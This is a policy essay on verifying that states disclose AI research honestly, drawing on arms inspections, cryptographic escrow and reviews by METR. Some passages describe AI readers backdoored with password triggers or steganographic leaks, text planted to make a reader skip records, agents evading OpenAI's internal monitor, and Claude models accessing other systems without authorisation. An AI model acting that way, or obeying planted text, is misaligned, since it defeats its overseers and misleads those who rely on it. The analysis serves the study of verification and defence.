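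Syria's new government promised to help inspectors, and the UN's disarmament chief says in Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025) that it gave them full access to sites and personnel. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that by May of that year, Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information that more than 100 others might have been involved in the programme. Inspectors had visited over 20 locations and thought that Syria might have been required to declare at least four of them. They had also interviewed former weapons experts and received 37 boxes of documents.

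Progress was slow despite the cooperation. According to an OPCW (2026) report, experts from the old programme told inspectors in August 2025 about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, but the area was too dangerous to visit that year. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. In March, the OPCW withdrew its staff from Syria for several weeks as regional security worsened and several places in the country came under credible threat.

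The most important discovery came in May 2026, when a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Syria added 42 bombs to its declaration, and the OPCW verified their destruction in August. This was the first destruction of declared chemical weapons that the OPCW had verified in Syria since 2014, according to Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026). In early November, inspectors also found what they believe is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons.

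Inspectors took 17 months to find these munitions, even with a friendly government, willing witnesses and the old regime's papers. B could face a similar problem after a change of government in A. The new ministers might well make an honest declaration, but they would not necessarily know what their predecessors had hidden, or where.

### False assurance and false suspicion

Inspectors can fail by trusting a state that is hiding something or by suspecting one that isn't. The IAEA made the first mistake in Iraq before 1991. OPCW inspectors avoided it in Syria, where they repeatedly reported gaps in the declaration, but this did not prevent the attack on Khan Shaykhun. The 2003 invasion of Iraq followed from the opposite mistake, and the war killed well over 100,000 people.

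In 2003, many people made the mistake of treating gaps in Iraq's records as strong evidence of hidden weapons. Missing records are weak evidence whenever an honest state could easily have lost them too. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose an observer started with a 50 per cent belief that Iraq still had a stockpile, and that such gaps were 90 per cent likely if it did and 75 per cent likely if it had secretly destroyed the weapons and the records. The gaps should then have raised the observer's belief only to about 55 per cent. Between November 2002 and March 2003, Blix's inspectors made 731 inspections at 411 sites. They found a few empty chemical warheads and some missiles with too long a range, but no stockpile. If we also assume that the inspections had a 60 per cent chance of finding a stockpile that existed, they should have lowered the observer's belief to about 32 per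 cent.

How suspicious B must be before it acts also depends on what it plans to do. If acting against an honest state costs *S*, and failing to act against a dishonest one costs *T*, B should act when the probability that A is hiding something exceeds

*S* / (*S* + *T*).

If a needless question does 1 unit of harm and failing to ask a needed one does 19, B should ask as soon as the probability that the question is needed passes 5 per cent. If wrongly suspending the exchange does 60 units of harm and failing to suspend it when needed does 40, B should wait until the probability that suspension is needed reaches 60 per cent. The Security Council's demands on Iraq left little room for such graded responses, because Iraq had to prove its innocence and the United States treated each gap in its disclosures as a possible reason for war. B can ask questions on much weaker evidence than it would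 need for a penalty, provided A knows that a question is not an accusation.

### What carries over to AI

AI research leaves nothing that decays at a known rate, and a false date in a training log can look exactly like a true one, so B could not catch A the way the IAEA caught North Korea. The South African method is more promising, because B could account for A's compute much as the IAEA accounted for uranium, by adding up the chip-hours in A's logs.

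However, the comparison is weaker than it looks, because uranium can still be weighed after it enters a plant, while a chip-hour is gone once it has passed. If A deletes the log of a secret experiment and claims that the chips sat idle, nothing physical will be missing, as a drum of uranium would be, though a power company's records might show that the chips were busy.

Iraq's experience suggests that B should ask A to preserve its records from the day they sign the agreement. AI laboratories routinely delete old logs and saved copies of models to free up storage. If an honest A did so, it could end up like Iraq in 2002, unable to prove a true statement. A should therefore list what it deletes and allow B to witness important deletions. These measures would help only with future work. For research done before the agreement, A may have only the records it happened to keep, and B cannot rule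 out that someone rewrote them.

Defenders of the analogy can say that nuclear inspectors had to judge design work, computer calculations and research that used no uranium, as well as nuclear material, and that they learned to do so by comparing many imperfect sources. AI developers also produce far more detailed records than a uranium plant did in the 1980s, and an omission is easier to correct. Syria had to destroy the 42 bombs before the OPCW could close that issue, whereas A could send sixty missing reports in an afternoon and keep its own copies.

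The best argument against the analogy is that most of these states were under heavy pressure. Iraq had lost a war, Syria faced an American attack, and South Africa wanted to end its isolation. The Security Council could order Iraq to open every site, but the United States and China can each veto any such order. If A is powerful and shares knowledge voluntarily, it can refuse, as North Korea did, and B's main remedy is to stop sharing too.

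The cases are also unrepresentative, because historians study the scandals. The IAEA has reached its broader conclusion for dozens of states without scandal, and a reader who knew only about Iraq and Syria would think states lie far more often than they probably do. However, most of those dozens of states had no secret weapons programme to reveal, so their good record is little evidence of how a leading AI power would behave if it had a valuable discovery to protect.

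The largest difference may be how quickly AI research goes out of date. Much of it is obsolete within a year or two, whereas the bombs that inspectors found in Syria in 2026 were still dangerous at least a dozen years after Syria should have declared them. If B took that long to uncover what A had withheld, most of it would be worthless. The exception would be a hazard in systems people were still using, and B would have been exposed to it the whole time.

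## Can a state open its records without giving away its secrets?

Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after giving up its banned weapons, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it still had some. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue instead that Iraq was protecting Saddam Hussein. Nearly all the visits it obstructed were to his palaces or to the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, and the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had also penetrated the inspection teams. An inspector who confirmed that a palace contained no weapons could also have learned how to get past its guards.

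### When no level of openness suits both states

The inspected state has to open up enough for the other state to notice cheating, but not so much that the other would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. If one state needs more openness than the other can safely allow, they make no agreement, even when both would gain from one.

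Their model includes a condition for deterring secret work. Let *λ* be the chance that the work succeeds in a given period, and *τ* the chance that the inspecting state notices it if it has not yet succeeded. Let *S* be what the agreement is worth to the two states together, *G* what the cheat would gain by succeeding, and *k* the cost of the work. Leaving out a small discount for delay, an agreement can deter cheating if

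(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

If *λ* = 0.2, *S* = 10, *G* = 50 and *k* = 2, the inspecting state has to notice cheating at least 75 per cent of the time. The inspected state would have no reason to refuse such thorough inspections if they revealed nothing else. But suppose that inspectors who can notice cheating more than half the time also learn so much about the state's defences that their government would do better to attack. Then no level of openness is acceptable to both states.

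The model also assumes that a new weapon becomes known as soon as it exists. A withheld research result may never become known unless B detects it, which raises the required chance of detection in this example from 75 to 80 per cent.

By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, a research archive is especially hard to inspect. They expect the trade-off between openness and secrecy to be worst when the forbidden item is small, quick to make and similar to permitted items, and when other secrets are stored beside it. The record of one experiment on test recognition, for example, might include the code, the model's weights and the settings used to train it. An inspector who reads a training method can also take that method home, a problem that doesn't arise when arms inspectors count missiles.

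A may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and it feared that France would stop believing its promise of protection. A government that boasts about its AI laboratories might refuse access because the archive would show how far behind they are. So if A refuses, B should not assume that A is withholding research.

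The trade-off between verification and secrecy can be reduced. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify limits on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept its own proposal. Negotiators later settled on continuous inspection of only one missile factory, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspections because spies and newspapers could easily spot a battleship under construction.

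A could copy part of this by keeping the research it has promised to share and its most valuable training methods in separate buildings and on separate servers. That would work for tests of finished models, but less well for safety research that changes how A trains them.

Coe and Vaynman may overstate how often better inspections would have saved a deal. Their evidence that Iraq could have satisfied the United States comes partly from the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after an invasion had removed the regime whose survival was at stake. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that technology can make an agreement harder to reach, because tools that improve monitoring can also improve espionage. A tool that lets B search A's archive in an hour is useful for verification only if something stops B from copying what it finds.

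### Sealed records that A opens one at a time

A can limit what B sees by committing to all its records and revealing only a small part of them. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes such a scheme for North Korea. The United States wanted a full list of nuclear sites at the start of any deal, and North Korea feared that the list would be used as a target list if the talks failed. Under the scheme, North Korean diplomats could arrive with a cryptographic commitment to the whole declaration, in the form of a single short code on a piece of paper.

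For an archive of 1,000 research records, the steps would be as follows:

1. A adds two random numbers to each record. A picks one and keeps it secret, so that B can't work out the content by guessing. B supplies the other, which shows that A made the commitment after receiving it.
2. A runs each record through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a code of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from the code or find a second file with the same code.
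3. A joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one code is left. A gives that code to B.
4. B picks some of the records at random.
5. A opens each of those records and supplies about ten of the intermediate codes. B recalculates the final code. If it matches, A had committed to exactly that record, and B has learned nothing about the others.
6. B checks whether the opened records are true, for instance by repeating the experiments or questioning the researchers.

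Philippe and colleagues treat the random choice as optional, since North Korea might prefer to start with sites the Americans already knew about. Random choice is essential for A's archive, because A would never volunteer a record it had falsified.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 records are false. If B opens 60, the chance that it picks at least one false record is about

1 − (1 − 0.05)^60,

or 95 per cent. That is the chance of holding a false record, not of recognising it. If B's tests expose only half of the false records it opens, its chance of catching A falls to 78 per cent, and it would have to open about 119 records to get back to 95. The number of false records matters even more. If there are only five, opening 60 finds one about a quarter of the time, and B would need to open some 450, which is nearly half the archive.

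B learns the contents of every record it opens. If B opens 60 of 1,000 records, there is a 6 per cent chance that A's most valuable secret is among them. If B makes a new selection from the same archive each year, that chance rises to 46 per cent over ten years. A might therefore ask to keep 30 records of its choice closed. But if A had falsified 50 records, it would keep 30 of those closed, and B would have only a 71 per cent chance of opening at least one of the other 20.

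### Records that A never committed

Escrow does not help B detect records that A leaves out. If A has 1,060 records and commits to only 1,000, the final code is still valid and every opened record matches it. B could open all 1,000 without finding any sign of the other 60.

Philippe and colleagues partly solve this problem for nuclear sites. They lay a grid of about 151,000 points, roughly a mile apart, over the map of North Korea and give each point its own entry in the calculation. Most entries are commitments to "nothing here". If the Americans suspect a location, they can name its coordinates, and North Korea has to reveal the entry for that point. If the entry is "nothing here", inspectors visit, and finding a site would prove that North Korea lied about that location.

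No such map exists for research, because nobody can list every experiment that A might have run. The nearest substitute is probably a list of servers. A could commit to a statement of what each server did each day. For 1,000 servers that is 365,000 entries a year, which a computer can handle easily. If an informant told B that a server had been busy on 3 March, B could name the server and the date, and A would have to open that entry. This makes it harder to omit an experiment that ran on a listed server, though B still has to count A's chips to know whether the list is complete.

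More recent designs would reveal even less. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a state is within its treaty limits without revealing its warhead data. A could use the same mathematics to prove that the chip-hours in its sealed records add up to the total in its chip logs. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests that a state could commit to a declaration of its missile silos and let a public random number generator choose which empty ones to show to satellites. Both designs are still proposals. The silo scheme also relies on satellites to see that a silo is empty, and B has no such outside view of a research record.

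### Sending questions to the records

A could also keep every record closed and let B query the whole archive. Suppose A has given B 200 reports on test recognition. A program could read the full archive, count the experiments on that subject and release only the total. If the total is 260, B knows 60 are missing without having read any of them.

Confidential computing is meant to make this possible. The processor encrypts the data in its memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read it, and signs a statement of which program it is running. A and B would both inspect the program beforehand. It would first recalculate the final code of A's escrow, to confirm that A had loaded the records it committed to, and then answer the agreed questions. The non-profit OpenMined has tried a simple version with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, in which an evaluator ran private tests on a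 model inside such hardware. The pilot worked, but it used a small public model in place of a secret one and did not test whether the arrangement could withstand an attack.

Present hardware is weak against physical attack. In October 2025 academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they intercepted the traffic between processor and memory in protected Intel and AMD machines and extracted keys that can be used to forge a machine's report of what it is running. The attack requires physical access, which a state always has to its own computers. If the machine were in A's building, A could fake the answer, and if it were in B's, B could steal the archive.

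The two states could instead jointly build and guard a small data centre. Each might buy half the machines from ordinary shops, so that neither knew in advance which ones to tamper with. Both would inspect the building, cut it off from outside networks and shield it against radio signals. A would bring its archive on disks, and both would watch the disks being destroyed afterwards. This is close to the missile sensor of the 1980s, which also produced one agreed answer about an object that the inspectors weren't allowed to examine.

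B can still learn secrets through the answers themselves. Twenty yes-or-no questions, each based on the last answer, can pick out one possibility from about a million. That is enough to extract a valuable training setting because, as Scher points out, algorithmic secrets are often small. A would therefore want to approve every question in advance and limit their number. A would also prefer to give counts for large categories, since answering "how many experiments concerned this one method?" reveals that A has the method. But B would want narrow questions, because a broad count can hide a few missing records.

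No building or processor can help if A leaves records out. A might keep the sixty reports at home and load an archive that really does contain 200.

### AI systems that read and then forget

A simple program can count records by label, but A writes the labels. Someone or something has to read a study filed under "user behaviour" to judge whether it is really about test recognition. A human reader would remember the contents, but an AI system could in principle read the whole archive, answer the question and then have its memory erased.

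*NDAI Agreements* (2025), an economics paper, addresses a commercial version of this problem. An inventor has to reveal an idea before an investor will pay for it, but an investor who has seen the idea may no longer need to pay. In the paper's solution, AI agents for both sides meet inside secure hardware. The inventor's agent reveals the idea, and if the two agents can't agree on a price, the hardware deletes everything. The paper finds that even when agents make mistakes, limits on what they may pay or accept preserve most of the benefit. If the idea is worth more than the hardware can protect, the inventor reveals only part of it.

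The last case is probably the usual one between states. An intelligence service will spend far more than an investor to break into a machine, so A would keep its best work out of the archive, and a partial archive can't show completeness. The agent's task is also different, because an investor needs to know what an idea is worth, which the agent can express as a price, while B needs to know whether A left anything out of the archive it assembled.

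The states would also have to agree on the reader. A might have trained a reader it supplied to overlook certain records, and B might have trained one to hide stolen details in the wording of its answers. Testing would not rule out either problem, because a model can behave normally until a password appears in its input. It would help to choose a model that a third party had published before the negotiations began, and to restrict its output to a number or a choice from a short list. The states could also use two readers from different developers and investigate any disagreement. Even then, A could plant text in a record that instructs the reader to ignore the next fifty records.

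An AI search of records can miss relevant material even if nobody has sabotaged it. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic used an AI system to search for evaluations in which its Claude models might have reached the internet when they should not have. The system scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further incidents as serious as the first four.

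Anthropic owned the records, could read all of them and wanted to find the incidents, yet its first search was incomplete. An honest A could make the same mistake and sincerely tell B that there was nothing more. The omission came to light because Anthropic had to prepare records for an outsider, before the outsider had looked at anything.

### What outside reviewers have learned inside AI companies

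Reviews by people are much further along than reviews by machine. In October 2026 METR published two that show what private access can add.

The lighter review concerned Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (behaviour their developers did not intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. But the internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these suggested to the reviewers that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public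 evidence implied.

OpenAI gave outsiders much deeper access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks testing the system that watches OpenAI's own AI agents. They could read the company's code, the monitor's instructions and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. According to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026), the two testers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and had an escort on site.

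The reviewers found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitor. They also found that, when they arrived, it did not cover reinforcement learning training at all. Nobody could have discovered this gap from the monitor's records, which included only what it watched. The reviewers could compare its coverage with everything else that OpenAI's agents were doing. B would need a similar overview of A's laboratories to notice that a whole category of work was missing from the archive.

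OpenAI says it has since corrected every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers have not checked this, and OpenAI redacted details of the most serious flaw. B should expect the same problem from a visit that ends on a fixed date, because its visitors would not be there to check whether A had repaired the flaws they found or only said so.

A third review, which METR published in November, came closest to A's most valuable secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff more than eleven weeks, and drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR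 concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic allowed METR to publish that conclusion but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers. The reviewers saw enough to form a judgement, but everyone else has to decide whether to believe them. The agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. B should insist on the same term, since A could otherwise remove the decisive evidence without B knowing it existed.

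The private material also showed that a public summary was misleading. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two and said that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement gave the central estimate fairly but left out the uncertainty, which was what mattered for the threshold. Replication would not reveal such an omission. B could find it only by comparing A's summaries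 with the documents behind them.

### From cooperative companies to rival states

These companies invited the reviewers in and had reasons to want a good report. A state that has falsified its records would choose the interviewees, prepare the computers and keep the visitors away from certain buildings. METR's findings are therefore good evidence that deep access reveals faults an organisation hasn't tried hard to hide, but weak evidence that it would reveal faults a government is determined to conceal.

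The reviewers also depend on the companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges strong ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. The criticism seems right about authority but perhaps too harsh about the results, since METR published conclusions that were awkward for both companies. The lack of authority would matter more between states, because A could expel the reviewers as soon as they got close to finding something it was hiding.

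Coe and Vaynman nonetheless suggest a neutral reviewer as one remedy. It would see A's secrets and tell B only whether A was complying. Rival companies have shared a reviewer before. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the AI agents they use internally. But all four are American companies and can sue in the same courts if a reviewer leaks their secrets. Washington and Beijing would each fear that the other had recruited someone on the review team, with good reason given the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq. They would also struggle to find experts who understood the records, had no loyalty to either side and did not want to work for an AI company afterwards.

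### A trial between two governments

Most of the disagreement is about how much cheating each arrangement would reveal and how much secret information it would leak, and nobody has measured either. Two governments could measure both by trying the arrangements on records that neither much minds disclosing, such as safety tests of retired models. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a precedent from nuclear testing.

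State A would assemble 1,000 genuine records. A neutral team would then secretly falsify 50, remove 60 others before A made its commitment, and plant invented secrets in the rest, such as a made-up training setting. State B would try to find the false and missing records. B's intelligence service would separately try to recover the invented secrets from whatever B had seen. The governments could repeat the test with sealed records alone, with agreed questions in a joint data centre, with an AI reader, and with human reviewers, then swap roles.

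The results would show whether any of these arrangements lets B find enough of the false and missing records, and leaks few enough secrets, to satisfy both states. The trial would need to be fairly large. If B recovered none of 20 invented secrets, the true rate of leakage could still be as high as 14 per cent, and B would have to recover none of about 60 to bring that limit down to 5 per cent. Missing records are harder to find than false ones, so B might well find most of the false records but very few of the missing ones.

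A trial like this can more easily show that an arrangement is unsafe than that it is safe, because B's intelligence service would probably hold back its best methods, as in a search for planted projects. Even if the arrangement passed, A would be wise to try slightly more valuable records next rather than go straight to its real archive.
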